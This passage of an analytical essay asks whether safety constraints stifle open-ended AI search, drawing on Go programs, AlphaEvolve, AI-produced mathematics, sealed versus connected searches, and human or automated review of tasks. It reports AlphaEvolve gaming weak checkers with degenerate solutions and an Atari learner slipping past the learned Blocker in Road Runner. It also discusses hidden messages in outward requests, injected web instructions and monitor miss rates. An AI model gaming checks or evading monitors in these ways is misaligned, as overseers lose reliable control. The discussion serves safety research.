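The limits of a board game are written in its rules, whereas biologists have to infer the limits under which life evolved. A program that plays Go can only place stones on a 19-by-19 grid. In formal mathematics, a program writes statements in a language with exact rules, and a second program checks every step. Searches in such closed domains have surprised experts, so supporters of constraints can cite them as evidence that designers can confine a search without losing unforeseen discoveries.

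### Why a closed domain has room for surprise

The cap set problem, for example, is to find the largest collection of points that contains no line. Each coordinate of a point is 0, 1 or 2, and three different points form a line if their sum is divisible by 3 in every coordinate. A collection with no line is called a cap set. With four coordinates there are 81 points, which correspond to the 81 cards of the game Set, and the largest cap set has 20 points. With eight coordinates there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ points and $2^{6561}$ possible collections, or about $10^{1975}$, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

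Checking one collection is easy, though, because any two points determine the third point on their line. For a collection of 512 points, the checker works out 130,816 third points, one for each pair, and looks up whether any is in the collection. This takes a fraction of a second, so a search can propose millions of wrong collections and waste only computing time.

### Go and chess

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. During a game, it also searched ahead through the most promising moves. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play at that stage, and commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a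 person choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match 4–1. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to the program the year before, said the 37th move was not a human move and called it beautiful.

Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had also rated a 1-in-10,000 choice, after which the program played badly. Even after training, AlphaGo still had gaps in its knowledge of a game defined by a few simple rules.

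AlphaGo's successors learned without the human games that might have accounted for its originality. AlphaGo Zero (2017) began with random moves and, after three days of playing itself, won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, then came to prefer some variations that professionals had not used. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155 and lost 6, and chess masters admired how readily it gave up pieces for long-term pressure.

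### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, searches for programs that construct mathematical objects. For cap sets, the researchers wrote a program that adds points one at a time and left the system to find the function that decides which point to try next. A language model receives some of the best versions of that function so far and writes a new one. The system runs it, discards it if it crashes or produces an invalid set, and otherwise scores it by the size of the set and stores it. Several populations of programs evolve separately, and the system periodically restarts the weakest populations from the best programs in the others.

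After about a million samples from the language model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Through a related construction it also raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years. The best upper bound is about 2.756, so the true rate is far from settled. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, valued being able to read the programs and learn from them. The researchers noticed a symmetry in one program and used it to improve the bound further. People could therefore learn from the result, though they had chosen the question and the way of scoring answers.

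AlphaEvolve (2025) extends the method to whole programs and uses stronger language models. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, so using it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with $7\times7=49$. Because the entries can themselves be matrices, AlphaEvolve's method can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. The work for matrices of width $n$ then grows as $n^{\log_4 48}\approx n^{2.792}$, compared with $n^{2.807}$ for Strassen's method.

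Experts soon qualified this result. For ordinary numbers, a method with 46 multiplications had existed since 1970, although it can't be applied recursively, and other researchers quickly published a method with 48 multiplications that needs no complex numbers. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about three quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time. Terence Tao and three colleagues later tried it on 67 problems. Tao reported that it was very good at exploiting weak checkers, for example by submitting degenerate solutions that scored well without answering the question. A quick automatic check therefore protects a search only if it tests exactly what people care about.

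### The mathematics of 2026

Passing a checker also doesn't show that a result is new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that an OpenAI manager claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

One of the much stronger later claims concerned Erdős's question of how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best, which would mean that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. According to OpenAI, an internal model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least about $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta>0$. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and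 wrote a companion paper explaining it. The model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without citing them properly. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success.

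On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. If the 372 are all the model solved, it succeeded on about 9% of the problems it tried. The true rate may be higher, because International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the 372 as the results OpenAI considered significant enough to publish.

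Reviewers disagreed about the 700 AI mathematical works that OpenAI published. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of the texts AI slop, and Michael Douglas of Harvard speaks of a new era. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

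In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released what he says is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he adapted Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Anthropic's model Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

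### What has been checked

Much of the confidence in these results rests on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. Lean confirms that an argument establishes the statement in the file, but people still have to make sure that the statement is the problem they meant. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that its contributors confirmed for Alpöge's proof:

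1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
3. The theorem at the end is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
4. The exported proof passes Lean's own checker and several others written in different programming languages.

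Few other results have had so thorough a check.

| Result | Checks so far | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Outside mathematicians verified the proof | – |
| Navier–Stokes, a version with an outside force (September) | Lean proof | The written paper doesn't match the Lean proof |
| October's 372 families | Lean proofs for 42% | Whether those formal statements match the original problems, and whether the other proofs are right |
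| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (October) | Lean proof, which five physicists matched to the problem | The physicists don't claim to understand the full written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | All four checks above | Nobody fully understands the proof |

The 42% figure comes from Leech and colleagues, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found the Navier–Stokes mismatch. Hansen thinks the formal proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes the physicists' review.

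Formal checking is getting much faster. Quanta Magazine reports that a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

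A result can be correct without being surprising. Edward Witten, who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that the proof builds on a programme Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. Answers that contradicted what experts believed, such as the unit-distance result, are stronger evidence of surprise. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. If the disproof holds up, it will be a larger surprise of the same sort.

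### Which of these searches are open-ended

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, treating the successive versions of the program during training as its artifacts. The sequence was novel because new versions kept beating people who had studied the earlier ones, and learnable because people who studied the program's play did better against it. They call the system narrow, since self-play in one game cannot combine ideas from distant fields. They also credit the rules of Go with making the search tractable, and think people can learn from AlphaGo's play largely because people invented the game.

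Although AlphaGo had a fixed goal, winning, it kept producing novelty because it played against itself, so every improvement raised the standard for the next one. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve lack this rising standard. They keep an archive, but a person supplies each problem with a fixed score, and the search ends once the score stops improving. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the October results came from one fixed procedure. They therefore look like thousands of separate directed searches. However, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that the model had probably posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. A system that also chose its problems would be closer to an open-ended search.

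The definition by Hughes and colleagues, which requires artifacts to stay both novel and learnable for an observer, also implies a limit on novelty in finite domains. Suppose a domain allows only $N$ artifacts, the system involves no randomness, and an observer stops learning and makes the same forecast for everything that follows. The observer's error can then take at most $N$ values. Once the system has produced its most surprising artifact, nothing later can be harder to predict, and novelty ends. Go is finite in this sense, but it has about $2\times10^{170}$ legal positions, so no program will reach the limit.

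Practical limits come much sooner. Hughes and colleagues expect the obstacle-course system POET to plateau once its walkers can cross every terrain its generator can describe. They think that AdA, whose novelty began to level off after about a month, would almost certainly stop being open-ended if it were given ten times the computation. Mathematics has no such ceiling because there is always another theorem, but they warn that a search through all of mathematics may end up proving obscure theorems.

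Proofs that nobody can follow are a problem for the other half of the definition, learnability. Hughes and colleagues note that a system stops being open-ended for human observers if its artifacts become too complex for people to understand, because it is no longer learnable. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines of code. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, the number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture has made his own work easier, but that he doesn't know whether anyone understands it. People can use such a theorem without learning anything that would help them predict the next one. This lack of understanding may be temporary, since Alpöge says he intends to understand his proof and write it up properly, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on its results.

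### From a closed domain to a safety rule

The rules of Go don't stop a program from finding anything people wanted it to find, since an illegal move, such as placing two stones in a row, isn't a better strategy. In the notation of the pessimistic argument, almost nothing permitted can be reached only through the forbidden set, so $L(F)$ is close to empty. A safety rule also removes artifacts that work, so the search may lose much more.

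A closer test is to forbid a move within the game. In 2020 DeepMind and Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, retrained AlphaZero on altered rules of chess, including a version without castling, which moves the king to safety behind its pawns. The program developed rich play under the new rule, and Kramnik thought the ban made the game livelier. This is encouraging, but the experiment measured how good the new game was, and nobody counted the strategies lost to the ban. Castling is also easy to define and detect, and the things a safety rule forbids rarely will be.

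### Exploring a space and changing it

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in new ways, exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing space of ideas, and transformational creativity changes the space itself. Move 37 was exploratory, since the rules of Go stayed the same. The mathematicians who dropped Euclid's parallel axiom and developed new geometries transformed the space. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) apply Boden's scheme to methods that generate scientific ideas with language models. They judge that current methods mostly combine or explore, and that transformation remains elusive. They base this judgment on how the methods work, and it reflects tendencies more than measured results.

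*Beyond Fixed Representations* makes the distinction more exact by describing two gaps. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing a new concept and keeping it for later use. Let $L^B_{\mathcal L}(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a search can find with budget $B$ in the language $\mathcal L$, and infinity if it finds none. Adding a concept $\pi$ gives a larger language $\mathcal L'$. The concept counts as generative for a family of tasks $F$ if it repays its own length,

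$$L_{\mathcal L}(\pi)+\sum_{f\in F}L^B_{\mathcal L'}(f)<\sum_{f\in F}L^B_{\mathcal L}(f),$$

and if some tasks that were out of reach become solvable. Suppose ten tasks each need 100 lines of code, and a new 300-line function cuts each solution to 40 lines. The total falls from 1,000 lines to 700, so the function pays for itself. To count as generative, it must also bring some task within reach that the search could not solve before.

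The two conditions don't quite work together as written. If any task was unsolvable before, the right-hand side is infinite, so the inequality holds whenever the new language makes every task solvable, however long the concept is. Comparing lengths only over tasks solvable both before and after would fix this.

The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging a new concept whose value will show only in questions that nobody can yet ask. Entropy and the gene, two of the examples given, did not become important by scoring well on an existing measure. *Beyond Fixed Representations* ranks systems by how much of both gaps they close.

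| Level | What the system can change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; it answers within a given frame | Standard language-model assistants |
| L1 | Its candidate solutions, by repeated trial against a fixed checker | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve |
| L2 | Some of its own building blocks, within a domain and tests that people supply | DreamCoder, which saves reusable pieces of program |
| L3 | Its concepts and its standards of evaluation | None |

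This assessment dates from July 2026, before most of the results above, which cast some doubt on the half about vocabulary. Lean's checker is fixed, but anyone writing in Lean can define new objects and build on them. Definitions add no theorems in principle, since a defined term can always be replaced with its meaning, but in practice they make long arguments possible. With 30 definitions, each using the previous one twice, a single symbol can stand for an expression with $2^{30}$ parts, about a billion. A search with a fixed checker can therefore enlarge its own vocabulary and find more with the same budget.

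Alpöge's library depends directly only on Mathlib, so he and Claude had to supply everything else its 17 million lines needed. No one knows whether any of it amounts to a new concept that other mathematicians will adopt. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory of human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built.

The verifier gap looks much more solid. Lean can establish that a theorem is true but can't determine whether it matters, and Buzzard's count of seven relevant manuscripts out of 30 suggests how much of that judgment is left to people. A system that closed this gap would set its own standards, which would make it more open-ended but also remove the fixed check that has made formal domains easy to supervise.

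### Products that do little by themselves

A Go move has no effect outside the game, and a proof has none until somebody uses it. Designers of systems that search these domains had little reason to forbid any region of the search, so the record contains almost no cases in which a safety rule could have prevented a discovery. The record does support confining a search to harmless subjects when those subjects contain the discoveries people want. A search for new drugs or materials cannot be confined in the same way, because its products are useful only for what they do in the world.

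Some products of formal search could do harm. Willison notes that Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for cryptographic weaknesses, at a cost of $100,000 in tokens. Such a weakness is a piece of mathematics, but it could help an attacker read private messages. Google has used code from AlphaEvolve to schedule work in its data centres, where a bad program could do real damage.

The newer systems are also less closed than AlphaGo, which could only place stones. OpenAI found its unit-distance proof with a general-purpose model, and a model that can write Lean can usually write other programs too. The checker limits which proofs people accept, but it doesn't limit what else the model can do while it searches.

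## Whether open-endedness needs the physical world and human culture

Mathematics suits a search confined to a sandbox because the proof checker can run inside it. But a new drug has to work in a body, and a new tune has to please listeners. If an open-ended search needs contact with bodies and listeners to keep producing novelty, isolation will not only exclude the few artifacts that can't be tested in a sandbox but eventually stop the search from producing anything new.

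### Worlds that level off

For decades, artificial-life researchers have tried to build a closed world that keeps producing new things. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, reports that most of their systems soon reach a nearly stable state, after which nothing qualitatively new appears. Tierra is the best-known case. *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a 2015 workshop in York, says that Tierra's parasites and hyperparasites were surprising, but that each run eventually reached a point where only neutral variations still appeared. Steen Rasmussen told the same workshop that in simulations of his protocell, a minimal self-copying chemical machine, evolution only improved its metabolic rate. He thinks protocells need a richer environment, but warned that adding complexity without a principle tends to produce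 "black tar".

Geb, a closed world of agents controlled by evolving neural networks, passed a statistical test for open-ended evolution, so the claim in O'Reilly's *Open-endedness* that no algorithm has shown even a hint of natural evolution's creativity is too strong. The test treats a component's persistence as a sign that it is useful, and checks whether useful components keep accumulating. Geb's agents evolved to follow, fight, flee and mimic. Alastair Channon, who built Geb, admits that it gets harder to see what the agents are doing as a run goes on, so the evidence that anything interesting is happening weakens even as the test's measurements keep rising.

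*Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) describes Genelife, a grid world in which each live cell carries its own rules of behaviour. Several versions kept generating new evolutionary activity, but the field still has few examples that everyone accepts as open-ended. So closed worlds usually level off, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they must.

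### What a simulator's author leaves out

Taylor (2018) thinks the problem is what the worlds contain. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* sorts novelty into three kinds, in a scheme close to Boden's. Exploratory novelty fits the existing description of a system, as when a simulated creature grows longer limbs. Expansive novelty adds a new instance of a familiar concept, such as legs in a world where creatures had only slithered. Transformational novelty needs a new concept, such as flight in a world where creatures had only moved along the ground.

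In biology, physics and chemistry always provided room for the last two kinds. A wing works because air already obeys the laws of aerodynamics, and the bird's ancestors only had to stumble on a shape that used them. Physical parts also have mechanical, electrical and chemical properties at once, so a part that evolved for one job can turn out to do another. Taylor calls such a part a transdomain bridge.

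Taylor (2021) points out in *Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building* that simulated objects usually have only one kind of property. A program in Ray's Tierra is only a list of instructions. The closest it could come to discovering a new phenomenon would be to gain, by mutation, an instruction its ancestor had not used, such as one that reads the system clock. Even then, Ray would have had to include that instruction in Tierra beforehand.

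Physical artificial systems do better, and Taylor gives two examples. In the 1950s Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician, ran current through a metal salt solution so that metal threads grew between the electrodes. By rewarding useful growth with more current, he got the device to respond to sound, which none of its parts had been built to detect. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a search for a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. One of the evolved circuits instead worked as a radio receiver, picking up signals from nearby computers. However, Taylor doesn't compare either example with a matched search in a simulator.

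The radio shows that the richness that makes matter a good medium for search also makes it hard to isolate. Nobody had meant the circuit to receive anything, but selection exploited a channel that the experimenters did not know was open.

Evolution in the physical world can continue for decades on a few chemicals in a flask, though. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, which began in 1988, has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks of the same dilute sugar solution. The experimenters supplied fresh solution every day but no new kinds of food. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, which had been in the solution from the start but which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Taylor and colleagues add that the bacteria's fitness gains fit a curve with no upper limit better than one that levels off.

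### Culture and the sense of what is interesting

A sealed search may also be limited by its lack of culture. In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, Borg, Buskell and colleagues define culture as information that passes between individuals through social learning, and argue that human culture is open-ended, as genetic evolution is. An idea can come from any number of sources, spread among people of the same generation, and change several times within one lifetime. Other animals also have culture, and some species build on earlier cultural traits, but Borg and colleagues argue that only human culture has become unbounded, with no preset limit on the new traits it can produce.

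Culture has stayed open-ended while having its own safety rules. Borg and colleagues describe food taboos in Fiji that protect pregnant women from miscarriage, and traditional ways of preparing cassava that remove its toxins. People follow both even though it isn't obvious why they work. In effect, these rules constrain the search over what people eat, and cooking kept developing under them. This is mild evidence that constraints and open-endedness can coexist, but Borg and colleagues chose these customs as examples of useful ones, and nobody knows which foods or medicines other taboos kept people from discovering.

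Culture also shapes which novelties people care about. Hughes and colleagues define the interesting features of an artifact as the ones an observer chooses to learn to predict. They consider human observers the most important and think language models have absorbed human notions of interestingness from the vast amount of human writing in their training data.

In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune applied this idea in OMNI (open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness). A common way to choose tasks for a learning agent is to favour those where its success rate is changing. This measure, called learning progress, avoids tasks that are hopeless or already mastered. But a large space of tasks contains endless trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four, and an agent can make progress on those for a very long time.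 OMNI therefore also gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and uses it to pick which of the others would be interestingly different. The agent then practises mostly on tasks that meet both criteria.

In the key ablation, agents trained on tasks chosen by learning progress alone, without the language model. They did worse than agents trained with OMNI, as did agents trained on random tasks. The result supports importing human taste, at least where there are many trivial variations, but it doesn't show that a search needs a live connection to people. A language model's weights don't change during use, so a designer could run a copy inside the sandbox.

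A successor, OMNI-EPIC, has a language model write the tasks as code for a physics simulator. POET can only vary the obstacles its designers listed, whereas code can describe almost any arrangement of objects and goals. The human culture imported through the language model now supplies new tasks as well as a judgement of them. The simulator's physics is still fixed, so the search can build more in its world, but this does not add the kind of surprise that Pask's device produced.

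### Novelty from within

The case against coupling starts from coevolution. When organisms compete with, eat or shelter one another, each change in one alters which changes would benefit the others, so the pressure to change can continue without any input from outside. Taylor counts this among the main drives of evolution on Earth, and thinks its weakness in most artificial worlds partly explains why they stall. In Tierra, for example, a protective rule that stops programs from overwriting one another kept them alive long enough to evolve, but also limited how they could interact.

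Taylor argues that coevolution by itself only keeps a population moving through a fixed space of possibilities. But a fixed space can be enormous. A chain of 100 parts, each of one of 20 types, can take about $10^{130}$ forms, and a computer that had tested a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested about $4\times10^{29}$. Taylor accepts the distinction between theoretical open-endedness, which never ends, and effective open-endedness, which lasts as long as anyone could need, and says he is interested in the second. Effective open-endedness doesn't require an infinite space, but size alone isn't enough, because most of those chains do nothing and the search needs a path of working ones. The practical question is whether a designer can build a large space with good paths.

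Taylor's framework also allows a sealed world to go beyond exploration. If parts combine into wholes that do things no part could do alone, new functions can appear without any new parts. Protein chemistry works this way, and so does mathematics when a new definition makes long proofs possible.

Participants in York disagreed about how far a finite world can go. Nathaniel Virgo suggested that larger search spaces, larger populations and more computer time might be all that is missing. David Ackley replied, in effect, that a finite system cannot be open-ended if open-endedness means repeated major transitions, in which individuals merge into larger individuals, as single cells did to form animals. Each transition leaves fewer and slower individuals. In a world with room for a billion cells, where every transition merges a thousand individuals into one, the population falls from a billion to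 a million, then to a thousand, then to a single individual with nothing left to compete with. Ackley's remedy is a design that keeps working as people add hardware. His objection applies to a small world, sealed or not, and a larger sealed world would delay the problem.

### When useful information runs out

The definition by Zhu and Van Roy, which requires useful information to keep growing in proportion to time, makes the dispute more exact. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about the environment, $H_t$ for the record of actions and rewards up to step $t$, $A_t$ for the next action and $\rho_t$ for its expected reward. The information needed to earn that reward, $B_{\rho_t}$, then satisfies

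$$B_{\rho_t}\le \mathbb{I}(\theta;A_t)\le \mathbb{I}(\theta;H_t).$$

The information in an agent's record limits how well it can do. Suppose designers seal the search at step $s$, and $\theta$ describes something outside the seal, such as how molecules act in the human body. The record gains no more information about $\theta$, so $B_{\rho_t}$ can never rise above $\mathbb{I}(\theta;H_s)$. If the record holds 1,000 bits about the body at step $s$, the search can keep designing molecules forever without reaching a level of success that requires 1,001 bits.

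If $\theta$ describes something inside the seal, such as a game, a proof checker or a simulated world, the limit doesn't apply, because the search can keep running trials. The inequality also doesn't account for computation. Axioms already imply their theorems, so a proof adds no information in this sense, though it may take years to find. A sealed drug search could likewise spend a long time working out what its 1,000 bits imply.

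An environment can also run out of useful information. Zhu and Van Roy show that if an agent chooses among a finite number of options, the information it can use never exceeds the amount needed to identify one of them, which is about 35 bits for 25 billion options. An unlimited supply of options doesn't help if their values are unrelated, because the average useful information after $T$ trials is at most $\log T$, or about 20 bits after a million trials. These limits hold however much the agent learns in total. If it could measure an option's value exactly, to endless decimal places, a single trial would give it infinite information, but almost none of that would help it choose.

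Their row of switches never runs out, even in a variant with a capped reward. Both versions are closed mathematical toys with no link to the physical world or to people, so open-endedness in this sense doesn't require contact with either. But every new switch is just like the last one. According to *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024), Taylor complained in 2002 that most artificial worlds produced only "more-of-the-same" innovations, and the same complaint would apply to the row of switches.

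### Four kinds of coupling

People who say that a search needs the outside world may mean quite different connections, which carry very different risks.

| Connection | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading recorded data | Knowledge and taste up to the date of the recording | Nothing |
| Querying live sources | New data that the search asks for | The requests, which can carry messages |
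| People judging products | Current human taste | The products, at least to the judges |
| Acting on the world | Results of the search's own trials | Whatever the trials do |

OMNI needs only a fixed model of human taste, but culture keeps changing, so a model from one year will gradually become a poor guide to what people want later. Hughes and colleagues argue more generally that a model trained on fixed data is not open-ended for an observer who can learn that data. They expect that an open-ended system will have to create its own knowledge and test it against a source of evidence, and they suggest the internet as one rich environment for this. A proof checker or simulator can also supply evidence inside a sealed environment, so the system needs the internet only when the evidence it needs is online.

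Some searches depend on people throughout. At the York workshop, Takashi Ikegami described a social network where users post photos and tag them. Over three years the vocabulary of tags grew, and certain tags prompted users to make new combinations and post more photos. He considers this an example of open-ended evolution, but it would stop at once without the users, who supply both the photos and the tags. A search for things people enjoy also depends on people. A model can stand in for the audience for some time, but eventually someone has to look at the results.

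Taylor's argument about physics requires a search to act on matter, but the experiment can be small and stay in a laboratory, as Pask's solution and Lenski's flasks did. A search for materials could control a few instruments in a locked room and still benefit from every property of its samples. This doesn't work when the search studies the public, a market or a living ecosystem, because nobody can confine these to a laboratory.

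No published experiment seems to have run the same open-ended search both sealed off from the outside world and connected to it. The closest evidence comes from AdA, a sealed system whose novelty eventually levelled off. It learned to handle a wider range of environments when its designers gave it more tasks or a larger neural network. Researchers could test the question directly by giving one copy of a self-improving coding system a frozen snapshot of the web, another a daily update and a third live access. They would then compare how long each copy kept producing artifacts that surprised people and taught them something.

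### What a one-way feed would preserve

A designer might let information in and nothing out. Software outside the sandbox could copy a fixed set of sources every night, and the search would read the copies without ever sending a request. This would keep the search's taste and knowledge current and provide a changing environment, which Taylor thinks a population needs to keep evolving.

Without access to the physical world, the search could not choose its own experiments. Suppose a drug has 1,024 possible doses, and every dose at or above some threshold has an effect. A search that can pick which dose to test finds the threshold in 10 tests by halving the range each time. A search that can only read reports on doses other people picked at random needs to see both the lowest effective dose and the one just below it, which takes about 1,500 reports on average. If the search has just invented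 the molecule, there will be no reports, because nobody else knows it exists.

A narrow outward channel would recover much of this. The search could send a short request to test a dose, and a person or a fixed program could check it before a laboratory ran the test. Choosing one of 1,024 doses takes 10 bits, which leaves little room for a hidden message. A request to make a new molecule takes more bits and much more judgement, because the checker has to decide whether the molecule is dangerous.

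Even a feed that only brings information in can cause harm. A web page can contain instructions written to mislead an AI agent, and a nightly copy would include them. The feed may also describe a dangerous technique that the designers had left out of the search's starting data, which would undo any attempt to keep it out of the search space. Filtering the feed is easier in one respect than filtering the search's own products, because people wrote most of the feed and others have already had some time to react to it.

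## Whether human approval of new tasks chokes discovery

Requiring human approval for each new task can hold back an open-ended search because it has to wait for an answer and the reviewer may refuse an idea that would have led to a discovery. A person can keep up with a few laboratory requests a day, but a search that invents its own tasks may propose thousands. Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait but doesn't improve their judgement.

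### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a search proposes 1,000 tasks a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each. Reviewing them all takes about 83 hours, or ten to eleven people working eight-hour days. A team of four can review 384 tasks a day, so either the search slows to that rate or the backlog grows by 616 tasks every day.

Waiting for human approval causes the longest delays when a discovery depends on a long chain of new tasks. If reviewers answer overnight, a discovery that needs 20 new tasks in succession takes about 20 days, however fast the computers are. An archive helps because the search can work on other tasks while one awaits approval, but each chain still advances only as fast as reviewers approve its tasks.

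If a program flags 5% of tasks as risky and people review only those, the fifty flagged tasks take about 4 hours. A chain of 20 tasks then waits for review once on average, but some chains will wait much more often. The descendants of a risky task are likely to be risky too, so a chain that runs through a risky area may wait at almost every step.

The program will also miss some dangers. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 daily tasks are dangerous and it flags 8 of them. Two dangerous tasks a day then start without review, or 60 in a month. Reviewers could spend another 4 hours a day on 50 unflagged tasks picked at random. They would have only about a 10% chance of picking either of the two on a given day, but a 96% chance of finding at least one over a month, provided they recognise the danger. Random checks would therefore rarely stop a particular dangerous task, but reviewers would soon learn that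 the program misses some.

The program is least reliable on tasks unlike any it has seen, and an open-ended search keeps producing those.

### Training a program to replace the reviewer

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch a learning program play Atari games and block disastrous actions. Atari games have no real disasters, so the researchers chose some outcomes to count as disasters. Each time the person blocked an action, the game received a safe action instead and the program received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions, called the Blocker, took over for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers wanted no disasters at all, so they set the Blocker to block doubtful actions too.

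| Game | What counted as a disaster | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No disasters |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | No disasters |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the learner caused more than ten thousand disasters in each game. Blocking did not visibly slow its learning, and blocked learners earned more than learners that received penalties but could still cause disasters. In Space Invaders, the ban ruled out the strategy of shooting a slit through the barriers and attacking from behind it. Saunders and colleagues report that their learner did not appear to use this strategy and that blocking it did not hurt the score. However, a search for many different ways to play would have lost this one.

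The Road Runner result took a second attempt. Learners in this game tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the second. The first Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker let this through, presumably because that part of the screen looked different from its training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level of a learner without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate to a twentieth but did not eliminate deaths.

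The learner tried things at random and was rewarded for whatever got through, so it fooled the Blocker without planning to. A search that rewards novelty would add an incentive to visit places the Blocker had never seen.

### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time $C$ needed to train a Blocker as

$$C = t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of disasters the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per disaster. For Pong the figures were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations per example, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the learner had learned to avoid disasters, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. If the person had started watching then, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken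 110 days.

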